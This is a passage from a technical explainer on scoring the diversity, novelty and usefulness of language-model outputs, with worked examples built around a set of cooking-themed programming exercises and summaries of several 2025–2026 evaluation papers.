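| 10 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 19.4 | 0.19 |

Dividing by K doesn't help, since the larger set then looks worse instead of better. Cluster counts also rise with K, and distinct-n falls because C grows. Scoring sets of equal size avoids these problems. If one generator has returned more outputs than another, we can draw many random subsets of the smaller size from the larger set and average their scores. Ecologists call this rarefaction.

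**Text length.** *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) uses rarefaction to control for the length of texts as well as their number. It compares early and late phases of long conversations between models by cutting the text into blocks with the same number of tokens, drawing equal samples from both phases and averaging over 200 draws. The late phase was slightly less diverse, with a normalised Vendi Score of 0.696 against 0.716 for the early phase. Without equal blocks, a change in message length could easily produce a gap that small.

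Scores can also fail on very short or very long texts. Chen and colleagues use a word-overlap score that measures the share of an output's words that fall outside any run of L words also found in another output, averaged over L from 5 to 12. An output with fewer than L words has no such run, so it counts as entirely unique at that L. Two identical five-word titles would each get 0 at L = 5 and 1 at the seven other values, for an average of 0.875. Chen and colleagues mention this flaw, which rarely affects their outputs because most have over 100 words. One of their three embedding models cuts texts off after 384 tokens, so it would give identical embeddings to two exercises that differ only after that point.

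### Wording instead of substance

All of these scores can be computed for any set of outputs. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve of them on a task in which a model gets a few words, such as "walk, dog, take, park, couple", and writes sentences that relate them plausibly. They built sets of four sentences whose diversity they could control. The good sets contained either four ordinary sentences or a mixture in which one or two were paraphrases of another sentence in the set. The bad sets contained nonsensical sentences, sentences with their nouns shuffled, or sentences with all their words in random order.

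GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, five times, with instructions not to treat nonsense as diversity. On 70 pairs of good sets, its preferences matched those of five trained annotators 80.6% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45. Zhang and colleagues then counted how often each score matched GPT-4o on which of two sets was more diverse, comparing good sets only with good sets and bad sets only with bad sets. The table gives the results for sentences written by GPT-4-turbo. Random guessing would match GPT-4o 50% of the time.

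| Score | Good sets | Bad sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − Self-BLEU (3-grams) | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi Score on embeddings, order 0.5 | 80.2% | 81.1% |

Self-BLEU did much worse than guessing on the bad sets, probably because scrambling the words destroys shared n-grams, which raises the diversity score. It can also fail on well-formed sentences. In one example, four rewordings of a sentence about a couple walking their dog in the park got a higher Self-BLEU diversity (0.593) than a more varied set (0.486). The Vendi Score ranked the two sets correctly, giving the rewordings 1.92 and the more varied set 2.69.

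Embedding scores rank sets well within each quality level, but they don't penalise low quality. The average Vendi Score (order 1) was 2.01 for ordinary sentences, 1.55 for sets with three versions of one sentence, 2.04 for random word order and 2.63 for nonsense. A generator could therefore score highest by writing nonsense. Zhang and colleagues recommend embedding-based scores over wording-based ones, and say nobody should evaluate diversity without considering quality.

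Diversity scores match human judgement better when all outputs are sound. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators first confirmed that every set of generated proposals was coherent, plausible and on topic, and the Vendi Score then agreed with their majority judgement of diversity 87% of the time. People may also find it hard to judge diversity separately from quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had three evaluators rate sets of five stories, and they rated one method relatively less diverse than its automated score suggested. The paper suggests that readers may not give high diversity ratings to poor stories, however different they are.

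In the commonsense task, different sentences usually describe different events, and embeddings capture those differences well. Exercises on the same theme and concept are much more alike, and embeddings are less reliable at telling them apart. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an extreme case, in which all the outputs are correct solutions to the same mathematics problem. It distinguishes surface-level diversity (wording, notation, layout) from approach-level diversity. Two solutions have different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint, for example coordinate rather than classical geometry.

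They first had 17 annotators with engineering-related degrees label 80 pairs of solutions. Two people labeled each pair, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. Embedding and 2-gram distances often contradicted the labels, both by placing different approaches close together and by placing solutions with the same approach far apart. Lee and colleagues identify two causes. First, solutions share scaffolding, such as restated conditions and the formatting of the answer. In the median problem, the average word of a solution occurred in 61% of all correct solutions to that problem, and both distances distinguished approaches much less well where this overlap was high. Second, light changes of wording or notation were enough to push two solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

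They then scaled up to 469 problems for which they could confirm at least three workable approaches. GPT-5.2 sorted the correct solutions to each problem into clusters by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed. Lee and colleagues used the clusters to test whether each diversity score could identify the more diverse of two sets of four solutions, where one set contained one more approach than the other. The scores did well at telling one approach from two, but much worse at telling two from three or three from four, which are the comparisons that matter between two decent generators. This held for n-gram, Self-BLEU and embedding scores and for two scores designed for mathematics. In a separate test on pairs of solutions, cosine distance was the weakest of three measures for each of the three models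 that wrote the solutions, and plain 2-gram distance was the strongest for two of them. Using Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge instead of GPT-5.2 led to the same conclusions.

Cooking exercises probably fall between the two tasks. Their shared theme, concept and format are the same kind of scaffolding, but the required programs can differ more than solutions to one problem can. A simple improvement is to embed only the description of what the program must do, without the headings and boilerplate.

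Lee and colleagues mainly recommend counting approaches with a judge whose clusters match human labels. Their first prompts produced too many clusters, separating solutions that differed only in notation or in an extra verification step. The final prompt lists the differences to ignore and instructs the judge to merge when in doubt and to recheck every pair of clusters at the end. The judge clusters long lists in chunks of eight, then clusters one representative from each resulting group. Scoring 150 problems with up to 64 solutions each cost about $7.

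The count is reliable only if nobody optimises for it. When Lee and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for approaches that an open-source judge considered distinct, the number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell by 18% according to that judge, and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in the training. Anyone comparing generators should therefore use a judge that was not used to train any of them.

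Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compare the count with a human standard. They collected enthusiasts' solutions to 80 American competition problems from the website Art of Problem Solving and grouped them into 217 "strategy families", about 2.7 per problem. Solutions belong to the same family if they share the decisive step of the argument, even if the order of calculation or style of explanation differs. Two pairs of coders independently sorted solutions to 30 of the problems, with 93.3% agreement (kappa 0.865).

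Four models then solved each problem once with as many distinct strategies as possible. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash coded the answers, and people settled their disagreements. When asked for a single solution, all four models got at least 95% of the problems right. Their totals of distinct valid strategies varied much more: 184 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 152 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 151 for GPT-5.4 and 110 for Claude Opus 4.6. Together they produced 50 valid strategies not in the human collection.

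Yang and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report strategy diversity alongside accuracy. That seems right, but the comparison with people is harsher than it looks, since the 217 families are pooled from a whole community and each model had one attempt. More attempts helped, but the strongest model still found only 39 of 55 human strategies after three runs on a subset of 20 problems. The prompt also let each model decide how many solutions to offer, so a low count may partly reflect a choice to offer fewer.

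The number of clusters depends on how finely the solutions are sorted. One of the 80 problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from nine coloured cubes. Some people consider each colour that could supply the leftover cube and add up the three cases. GPT-5.4 counted all the colourings and subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour. Both methods were coded as the same family, though another coder might reasonably have separated them.

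Simply asking a judge to rate diversity from 1 to 5 leaves this decision to the judge, and judges differ. Chen and colleagues had five models rate 95 sets of ten outputs. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa, was 0.39 for diversity, compared with 0.59 for quality and 0.65 for novelty. One judge's average rating was 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than each other judge's.

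Chen and colleagues also compared three types of score, a judge's rating, embedding distance and word overlap, on 5,809 sets of ten outputs. When the scores ranked five generation methods, the average Kendall's tau between two types of score was 0.60 to 0.65. They take this to mean that conclusions about methods hold whichever type one uses. That is a generous reading, because a tau of 0.6 among five methods means that two scores order two of the ten pairs of methods differently. Noise does not explain the disagreement, since each score gave almost the same results on two random halves of the prompts. The scores measure different things, so anyone comparing methods has to decide which of those things matters.

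For exercises, we can ask the judge whether a student who has solved one has anything left to work out in the other. A1, A2 and A3 then form one cluster. B and C are less clear, because both involve counting time steps in a loop. But B loops over a given list, while C loops until the pot is empty, and a beginner who has just solved B may well get stuck on C. We count them separately, which gives four clusters.

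## Scoring novelty against a reference corpus

B, the oven exercise, counts as its own kind when we score the diversity of the six, because none of the other five resembles it. But a common textbook may still contain it word for word. Diversity scores cannot detect this because they only compare the outputs with each other. A novelty score compares each output with items outside the set, so the score depends on which items we choose.

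### New to the maker or new to history

Margaret Boden distinguishes two senses of "new" in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). *H-creativity* (historical) means having an idea that is new in all of history, and *P-creativity* (psychological) means having an idea that is new to the person who has it. H-creativity presupposes P-creativity, because an idea that is new in history must also be new to whoever has it (Boden, *Computer Models of Creativity*, 1998).

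*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) turns the two notions into scores for AI agents that write machine-learning code for past competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit programs that make predictions from data. Because nobody can list everything a model absorbed in training, the paper defines "new to the maker" more narrowly, comparing each solution with the agent's own earlier solutions in the same run. For H-creativity, it compares each solution with those that people published for the same competition.

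Boden's rule that every H-creative idea is also P-creative does not hold for these scores. Her "history" includes the maker's own past ideas, but a collection of human solutions does not include the agent's earlier attempts. If an agent finds an approach that no person has published and then submits it five more times, each repeat would get a high H-creativity score and a P-creativity score of zero. Someone who sees only the H-creativity scores might think the agent had six new ideas.

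### Choosing the reference corpus

| Reference corpus | What a high score means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Few of the output's phrases appear online | It misses reworded ideas, and newer models learn from text that it lacks |
| Published human work on the same task | People have not published this for this task | It lacks unpublished work and work from other fields |
| Papers supplied in the prompt | The idea goes beyond those papers | The idea may be well known elsewhere |
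| Other models' outputs | Other models rarely write this | People may write it all the time |
| The same model's default outputs | The new prompt or method changed what the model writes | Default outputs may be so uniform that any change looks large |

A teacher cares whether students can find an exercise in print, so published exercises are the natural reference corpus. Someone testing whether a new prompt makes a model depart from its usual outputs can compare the new outputs with the model's default ones, as *One Model, Many Modes* does.

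The choice of reference corpus can make the same text look original or ordinary. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) collected stories that people and ten language models had written from the same prompts, then asked human annotators which of two stories was closer in plot to a third. When the third story came from a model and the other two came from a person and a different model, the annotators picked the different model's story 91% of the time. A model's story will therefore tend to look more novel when compared with human stories than with other models' stories.

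The completeness of the corpus also matters, because almost any solution looks new when compared with only a few references. Bhushan and colleagues use every public notebook (a document containing a contestant's code) with a valid score, between 877 and 3,747 per competition. They mention one comparable benchmark that uses one to seven human solutions per task and another that uses only one. Even their collection leaves out the research literature, so a technique that is standard in published papers counts as historically new if nobody published a notebook using it for that competition.

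Novelty scores also depend on the corpus's date. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) compares texts with RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. A passage by Hemingway would score zero for originality because the web contains it. For human texts older than the corpus, the paper therefore removes every document that copies, quotes or cites the text before scoring it. Newer models cause the opposite problem. GPT-4 learned largely from later web pages and private data, so anything it copied from those would look original. The paper instead compares GPT-4 with text generated by three other models. Given the result of D K and Hatzel, this probably makes GPT-4 look less original relative to human authors than a complete web corpus would.

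Bhushan and colleagues compare each medal-winning human notebook only with notebooks from earlier days. Otherwise, later copies of a contestant's idea would lower the original notebook's novelty score. A textbook exercise used as a human baseline needs the same treatment, since other books and websites may have reprinted it.

### Counting word sequences that the corpus lacks

The simplest novelty score is the share of an output's n-grams that do not occur in the corpus:

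n-gram novelty = (n-grams of the output that the corpus lacks) / (all n-grams of the output)

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) illustrates n-gram novelty with letters as the units. The corpus consists of the words "hello" and "world", and the output is "lloyd". Only one of the output's five letters, y, is new, so the 1-gram novelty is 1/5. Two of the four 2-grams, "oy" and "yd", are new, so the 2-gram novelty is 2/4. The 3-gram novelty is 2/3 and the 4-gram novelty is 2/2, so the score for the same output rises from 20% to 100% as n goes from 1 to 4.

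The length of the n-grams can reverse a comparison, so a novelty score for a single length can mislead. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared text from early language models with human-written text that was not in the training data. In one collection, 6% of the 2-grams in the human text were new, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For 3-grams, the figures were 31% and 17% to 22%. But for n-grams of more than six words, the models' text was more novel.

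The Creativity Index of Lu and colleagues avoids choosing a single n. Its building block is L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that are not part of any sequence of L or more words that also occurs in the corpus. (The word-overlap score that Chen and colleagues used for diversity does the same thing with the other outputs in place of the corpus.) The index is the sum over a range of lengths:

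Creativity Index = Σ uniqueness(text, L)

Suppose a text has 20 words, its longest match with the corpus is seven words long, and it has no other match of five or more words. At L = 5, 6 and 7, those seven words are not unique, so the uniqueness is 13/20, or 0.65. At L = 8 and above, it is 1. Summing over L from 5 to 12 gives an index of 3 × 0.65 + 5 × 1 = 6.95, out of a possible 8.

A long text contains a huge number of word sequences, and looking up each one in 900 million documents would take too long. The search algorithm of Lu and colleagues needs at most two lookups per word of the text. If the corpus contains a sequence, it also contains that sequence without its first word. So after finding the longest match that starts at one word, the algorithm can move the start to the next word and continue from where that match ended.

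The algorithm can also count close paraphrases as matches. For novels, the human authors' index was 52% higher than the models' on average when only exact matches counted, and 103% higher when paraphrases were included. Much of the models' seemingly new wording was apparently a paraphrase of text on the web.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* suggests that exact matching gives an upper limit on novelty of meaning, since a text that repeats the words will usually repeat the idea. Low novelty for long n-grams is therefore good evidence of copying, but high novelty is only weak evidence of a new idea. An exercise about doubling the ingredients for a quinoa porridge may not share five consecutive words with any textbook, even if a textbook has the same problem with a different recipe.

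Studies that use similar n-gram measures disagree. D K and Hatzel point out that Lu and colleagues found professional authors 66% more original than models, and that training models on human preferences made them less original. Padmakumar and colleagues, who counted unseen n-grams specific to the task, found that such training raised novelty above the average human level. The studies used different human baselines, and average writers are easier to beat than professionals. The choice of n-grams may also play a part.

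### The nearest item and the average item

With embeddings, we can measure the distance from an output x to every item r in the corpus. There are two obvious ways to summarise the distances:

nearest distance = the smallest distance(x, r) over all r

mean distance = (sum of distance(x, r) over all r) / (number of items in the corpus)

Scoring novelty by mean distance to the corpus can rank a copy above a new exercise. Suppose the corpus has 1,000 exercises, and a generator copies an unusual one. The copy's distance is 0 to the original and 0.8 to each of the other 999, so its mean distance is 0.799. A second generator writes a new exercise at a distance of 0.5 from everything in the corpus, so its mean distance is 0.5. The distance to the nearest exercise is 0 for the copy and 0.5 for the new exercise, which ranks them correctly.

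People also seem to judge novelty more by the nearest item than by the average distance to all items. Bhushan and colleagues had three annotators rate how much 300 solutions differed from the agent's earlier ones. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the distance to the nearest earlier solution, 0.59 with the distance to the average of all earlier embeddings, and 0.50 with the mean distance. An LLM judge matched the ratings more closely than any of these distances. An agent had at most nine earlier solutions to compare with, and the mean distance would probably do worse against thousands of items, because a single match would barely change it.

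The distance to the nearest corpus item can only stay the same or fall as the corpus grows, so scores against corpora of different sizes are not comparable. An output that matches one obscure exercise also gets the same score as one that matches hundreds. The mean distance to the corpus is a reasonable choice for judging whether an output is unusual, if copying isn't a concern.

For the running example, suppose the corpus is a collection of exercises from published Python textbooks.

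| Exercise | Nearest exercise in the textbooks | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | Double every number in a list | 0.2 each |
| B | The same exercise about an oven, word for word | 0.0 |
| C | Count how often a number can be halved before it reaches 1 | 0.6 |
| D | Add one to a counter every minute | 0.9 |

The average novelty score over the six exercises is 2.1/6, or 0.35. B scores 0, although it added to the diversity of the set. The three doubling exercises each score 0.2 for the same task, because a novelty score doesn't account for repetition within the set. D, the broken exercise, is the most novel. It contributes 0.9 of the 2.1, and without it the average would fall to 0.24. A generator can therefore raise its novelty score by writing more unsolvable exercises.

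### An embedding search followed by an LLM judge

Distances between embeddings can reflect style as well as substance. An LLM judge can look for the substance, but reading thousands of notebooks for each new solution would be far too expensive. Bhushan and colleagues therefore use the embeddings only to find candidates for the judge:

1. A small language model summarises every solution in at most 200 words, using the same prompt for the agents' solutions and the human ones. This reduces the effect of coding style.
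2. An embedding model embeds the summaries, and a search finds the human solutions nearest to the agent's solution.
3. GPT-5 compares the agent's solution with these neighbours in six respects: how it breaks down the problem, its core algorithm, how it represents the data, how it learns, the structure of the whole program, and its use of knowledge about the subject. A respect counts as new only if the solution differs from *every* neighbour in it.
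4. The score is 0 if nothing is new, 1 for a minor difference, 2 for one major difference, 3 for two or three major ones, and 4 if at least four respects are new, including the breakdown of the problem and the algorithm.

Step 3 gives no credit for new combinations of known parts. If a solution takes its algorithm from one person's notebook and its data representation from another's, it scores 0 because each part has a precedent, even if no notebook combines them. Yet Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center names unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one of three main routes to creativity. The score can also be too high if the search misses the only human solution that uses the same approach, because the judge never sees that solution.

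The agent that used GPT-5 averaged 1.42 on this scale, compared with 0.74 for gold-medal notebooks that people submitted after the competitions had ended. To check whether the agents were merely doing something irrelevant, Bhushan and colleagues scored agents' solutions against notebooks from a different kind of competition, such as one about images instead of text. These mismatched solutions averaged 2.39. Bhushan and colleagues find this reassuring because the agents' real solutions scored well below it, but it also means that an agent that ignored its instructions altogether would get the highest novelty score.

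### A separate novelty score for each feature

A single number does not show what is new about an output. *GENIE* (2026) gives each story several novelty scores, one per feature, relative to a stated *population* of other responses to the same prompt. The method works as follows:

1. Ask a language model ten times to list the features that matter in creative writing, and cluster the answers. After some merging, this gave six features: agent (the characters), perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style.
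2. For each writing prompt, generate questions that any story written from it should answer, about 17 on average, and assign each question to one feature.
3. Have a model answer the questions for the story and for every story in the population.
4. Have an LLM judge rate how similar the story's answer is to each answer from the population, and take one minus the similarity as the dissimilarity. Leave out questions that a story does not answer, so that vagueness earns nothing.
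5. Average over the population, and then over the questions for each feature.

In symbols, for a feature f with question set Q and a population P,

novelty(story, f) = (1/|Q|) × Σ over q in Q of [(1/|P|) × Σ over p in P of dissimilarity(story's answer to q, p's answer to q)]

*GENIE* reports six separate scores and does not combine them. In a test with edited stories, changing a single feature shifted the scores, while paraphrasing hardly affected them.

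Suppose we apply the same method to exercise C, the ghost that eats soup, with ten ordinary exercises as the population. One question is about where the exercise takes place, and another is about what the program must compute. None of the ten is set in a haunted kitchen, so the dissimilarity is 1 for all of them and the score for setting is 1.0. Four of the ten also count the steps until some quantity runs out, so their dissimilarity is 0. The other six compute something unrelated, so theirs is 1, and the score for the task is 0.6. A teacher could see from these scores that C is newer as a story than as a programming problem. No one has tested *GENIE* on exercises, and we would have to generate new features and questions for them.

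The population in the story experiments contained 3,404 responses from 21 language models, and the scored stories came from 18 mostly newer models. A coherence filter first removed nonsensical texts, since these can look very novel. We saw the same problem with D, but a filter for incoherent prose would not catch an exercise whose description reads well and whose tests are wrong.

The population also has to be similar in form to the outputs being scored. Of the methods tested for making stories more novel, asking a model for several responses along with their probabilities appeared to be the most effective. But the stories it produced averaged 98 words, while those in the population averaged 488. *GENIE* concludes that the comparison is not representative, because very short stories come from a different distribution than full ones.

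Like the mean distance, the method averages over the population, so a story that copies one unusual member would score as highly as the original. The scores also depend on the length of the answers in step 3. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between scores from short answers and scores from answers of any length was 0.46 to 0.61, depending on the feature. Ignoring ties, the two versions put about 20% to 27% of all pairs of stories in opposite orders. Anyone who uses the method to compare generators should fix the answer length beforehand.

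### How finely to compare

A novelty score also depends on the level of detail at which items are compared, because two items can be the same at one level and different at another. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, compared novelty scores at two levels of detail. Six models each had 100 turns to improve a program that trains a language model. On each turn, the model proposed a change, and the system kept it only if the results improved. The reference corpus was the model's own earlier proposals in the run, so both scores measure novelty in Boden's P sense.

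*Exact-match novelty* is the share of proposals that differ from every earlier proposal in the variables changed, their new values, or both. *Variable-level novelty* ignores the values and counts a proposal as new only if the model has not changed the same variable, or the same combination of variables, before. If a model sets the learning rate to 0.001 and later to 0.002, the second proposal is new by exact match but not by variable.

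| Model | Exact-match novelty | Variable-level novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.22 |

The models' novelty scores range from 0.84 to 0.96 when measured by exact match, but only from 0.22 to 0.48 when measured by variable. GPT-5.5 ties for first by exact match and comes last by variable, because in 64 of its 100 turns it adjusted the same variables as in the turn before.

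Variable-level novelty, the coarser measure, seems more informative here than exact-match novelty. Changes to new variables or combinations made up 37% of all proposals but accounted for 63% of the total improvement. Across models, final improvement had a correlation of 0.79 with variable-level novelty and 0.27 with exact-match novelty. With only six models, neither correlation is statistically significant, and the experiment did not test whether pushing a model to explore more would improve its results.

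Zhao and colleagues also report "H-Novelty" scores of 0.85 to 0.94 for the four models whose reasoning they could read. An LLM judge read each model's reasoning and counted a proposal as novel unless the model explicitly based it on a specific outside source, such as a paper or an existing project. The judge did not compare proposals with a corpus, so a well-known trick would count as novel if the model didn't name its origin. The scores therefore probably reflect how often models mention their sources more than whether the proposals are historically new.

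Exercises could be compared at the level of their wording, story, task or programming technique. Exact match counts an exercise as new if "double the amounts" becomes "triple the amounts", but a student who has solved one would learn nothing from the other. The task is probably the right level for a teacher, and the score should be reported with the differences the judge had to ignore.

### Research ideas and open mathematical questions

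The literature on a research topic is too large and scattered to collect completely, so people who score research ideas compare them with a small part of it. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, generated 45,000 machine-learning ideas, most of them from prompts that contained the titles and abstracts of eight papers. They scored novelty in two ways, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

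For *local novelty*, an LLM judge compares the idea with the eight supplied papers. This is cheap enough that it was done for all 37,500 ideas generated from papers. The score shows whether an idea goes beyond the supplied papers, but such an idea can still be common knowledge. Local novelty is also unreliable for comparing methods of selecting papers, because each method supplies its own reference corpus. Ideas based on highly cited papers had the highest local novelty, 3.3 on average, either because the ideas were better or because those papers were further from the ideas' specific subjects.

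For *search-assisted global novelty*, the judge first searches the web for academic work in up to three rounds, then lists up to five of the closest papers with the main overlap and difference for each. Under its instructions, switching to a similar dataset, using a larger model or applying an established method to a nearly identical setting is normally not enough to count as new. Wang and colleagues used this procedure on 900 ideas.

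Local and global novelty can change separately. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of four model families, local novelty rose in three, while global novelty did not change significantly in any. The global sample is small and may be too small to show a modest gain, but a rise in local novelty alone is not evidence that models have become better at finding ideas that are new to the field.

Wang and colleagues warn that an idea looks more novel than it is when the search misses relevant papers. Their prompt requires the judge to report a confidence of at most 2 out of 5 if it finds little relevant literature, but does not limit the novelty score. Averaging the novelty scores without the confidence ratings therefore hides which scores may be inflated.

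Checking whether a mathematical question is new is harder still, because an answer may exist under other terminology or follow easily from a known theorem. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?*, produced 665 research problems in differential geometry, the study of curved spaces. Their prompt told the generating model not to restate known theorems and to pose only questions with unknown answers. A second model checked each problem against the same requirements and sent it back for revision if it found a fault. The instructions didn't ask either model to search the literature, so the reference corpus for these two checks was whatever the models could recall from training. Finally, people verified the problems and found that many were unknown to experts.

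Chen and Jiang do not report how many problems passed this last step, or how many experts looked at each. They write that "as far as the authors know" nobody has studied the two problems they print in full. This wording is honest, and it means the reference corpus is the experts' memory. A search like the one Wang and colleagues used would have taken little extra work, and its list of the closest papers would have given other mathematicians something to check.

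## Combining the three measures into one result

Five of the six cooking exercises are usable, so their utility is 83%. All six together form four clusters, with a Vendi Score of 3.46 and an average novelty of 0.35. These figures don't show that D, the broken exercise, supplies one of the four clusters and more than 40% of the novelty, because each figure summarizes one property across the whole set.

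Ranking generators also requires a rule for combining the three scores into one order. Several such rules exist, and they can produce different rankings.

### How the rule can pick the winner

Suppose generator X scores 0.95 for utility (u), 0.40 for diversity (d) and 0.35 for novelty (n), all on a scale from 0 to 1. Generator Y scores 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60.

| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
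| Arithmetic mean | (u + d + n) / 3 | 0.567 | 0.567 | Tie |
| Product | u × d × n | 0.133 | 0.180 | Y |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/u + 1/d + 1/n) | 0.468 | 0.563 | Y |
| Utility gate at 0.8 | Compare d and n only if u ≥ 0.8 | Passes | Fails | X |

The rules differ in how much a strong score can make up for a weak one. Under the arithmetic mean, X's lead of 0.45 in utility exactly cancels its deficits of 0.20 and 0.25. The product and the harmonic mean depend more on the lowest scores, and X's lowest (0.35) is lower than Y's (0.50). Under the gate, no amount of novelty can make up for half of Y's exercises not working.

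A teacher who gives exercises straight to a class should prefer X, while a textbook editor who reads everything and discards half may well prefer Y. The scores are not enough to decide between X and Y, so it is best to choose the rule for combining the measures before seeing the scores.

### Three numbers, or a gate first

The most cautious option is to report utility, diversity and novelty side by side and let readers weigh them. This suits a comparison whose readers have different needs. But the diversity and novelty figures should cover only the usable outputs, because otherwise D still gets credit for unusable ones.

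Removing the unusable outputs and measuring the rest is the gate:

effective diversity = diversity(outputs with utility ≥ the minimum)

Without D, the number of clusters falls from 4 to 3. The eigenvalues used to calculate the Vendi Score become 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Their entropy is 0.950, so the score falls from 3.46 to 2.59. The average novelty falls from 0.35 to 0.24.

A utility gate suits exercises because each one is either useful or not. It is cruder for stories, since a minimum of 3 out of 5 excludes a story rated 2.9 but counts one rated 3.1 in full.

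Gating leaves each generator with a different number of outputs, and cluster counts and Vendi Scores rise with the size of the set. That is an advantage here, because a generator with few usable outputs should score lower. However, every generator must have the same number of outputs, K, before the gate. Mean pairwise distance is a poor choice after gating. If two unrelated outputs pass, their mean distance is 1, the maximum, while forty outputs spread evenly over twenty unrelated kinds get 0.97. The Vendi Scores of these two sets are 2 and 20. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), which trains one model to write short hints that make another model's responses more creative, uses the Vendi Score after filtering for this reason.

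### Counting distinct valid outputs

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose three formulas for effective diversity. They tried them first on 108 open-ended programming tasks, which they made by removing the goal from competition problems. The prompt describes the format of the input, gives an example and names the function, and the model may compute whatever it likes. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something for every test input, and two programs are the same if they return identical results for all of them. The first formula is

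count = (number of distinct valid outputs) / K

The running example scores 3/6, or 0.5. This formula fits when sameness is a yes-or-no judgment and every generator returns the same number of outputs. The result is only as reliable as the validity check, which is lenient here because a function that always returns 0 passes it.

The count also falls as K grows. A model that can write only ten different programs scores at most 1.0 for ten outputs and 0.1 for a hundred. The appendix shows that the count tends to 0 for any model that can write only a limited number of different programs. This isn't a problem when K is fixed, and Shypula and colleagues use the count for most of their experiments. But when they look only at valid programs, the number left differs between models, so they instead use the mean pairwise distance, with every distance set to 0 or 1.

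As printed, the distance is 0 if both outputs are invalid or if both are valid and the same. It is 1 otherwise, including when one output is valid and the other is not.

If a generator returns 16 copies of one valid program and 16 invalid ones, 256 of the 496 pairs contain one valid and one invalid program, so the score is 256/496, or about 0.52. A generator that returns 16 copies each of two different valid programs gets the same score. One that returns 32 copies of a single valid program scores 0, but its score would rise to 0.52 if half of its outputs were invalid. In the running example, the printed formula gives 12/15 = 0.80, the same as the mean distance before gating.

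The appendix shows that if each kind of output makes up a fixed share of the total, the score for large samples approaches the probability that two randomly drawn outputs are of different kinds. The derivation doesn't mention invalid outputs, and the formula's stated purpose is to analyse subsets that contain none. Such subsets can't include a pair with one valid and one invalid output, so the slip probably had little or no effect on the published results. Anyone who applies the formula to a whole set should give a distance of 1 only when both outputs are valid and different. The running example then scores 7/15, or 0.47.

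The third formula, for texts that no program can check, avoids the problem:

distance(a, b) = V(a) × V(b) × (1 − similarity(a, b))

V is a judge's quality rating rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the judge also rates the similarity. Any pair that includes an output with V = 0 has a distance of 0. Quality now acts as a weight, so high quality can again make up for similarity. Two unrelated stories of quality 0.5 have a distance of 0.25, and so do two perfect stories with a similarity of 0.75. The formula fits creative writing, where quality is a matter of degree, as long as readers accept that trade-off. Shypula and colleagues found that the choice between plain and effective diversity can reverse the comparison between a model trained on human preferences and its untuned original.

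### Multiplying within each output

A similar adjustment works for novelty. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, score programs written for 1,859 problems with

creativity = average over all outputs of (quality × novelty)

Quality is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, so only working programs can earn credit for novelty. For a generated program u and a comparison program v,

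novelty(u, v) = [1 − cosine similarity(u, v)] + [1 − (4-grams in both) / (4-grams in either)]

A 4-gram here is a run of four characters. A program that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the comparison program and shares 30% of the 4-grams has a novelty of 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. Novelty runs from 0 to 3, because the cosine term can reach 2 and the 4-gram term can reach 1. Scores above 2 would require a negative cosine similarity, which is unlikely for two programs. On a sample of the results, the rank correlation between these scores and experts' rankings of creativity was 0.78.

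The problem determines which programs a solution is compared with. Some problems ban a technique used in an earlier solution, and novelty is the distance from a solution written without the ban. Others require a program that merges ideas from several existing solutions, and novelty is the average distance from those solutions. Wang and colleagues intend this average to discourage copying one source, but it does so only partly, as does the average distance from a whole corpus. If two sources are 1.2 apart, a copy of the first scores 0.6, the same as a merger that is 0.6 from both.

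It matters that the multiplication happens before the averaging. In the running example:

| Exercise | Utility | Novelty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 1 each | 0.2 each | 0.2 each |
| B | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

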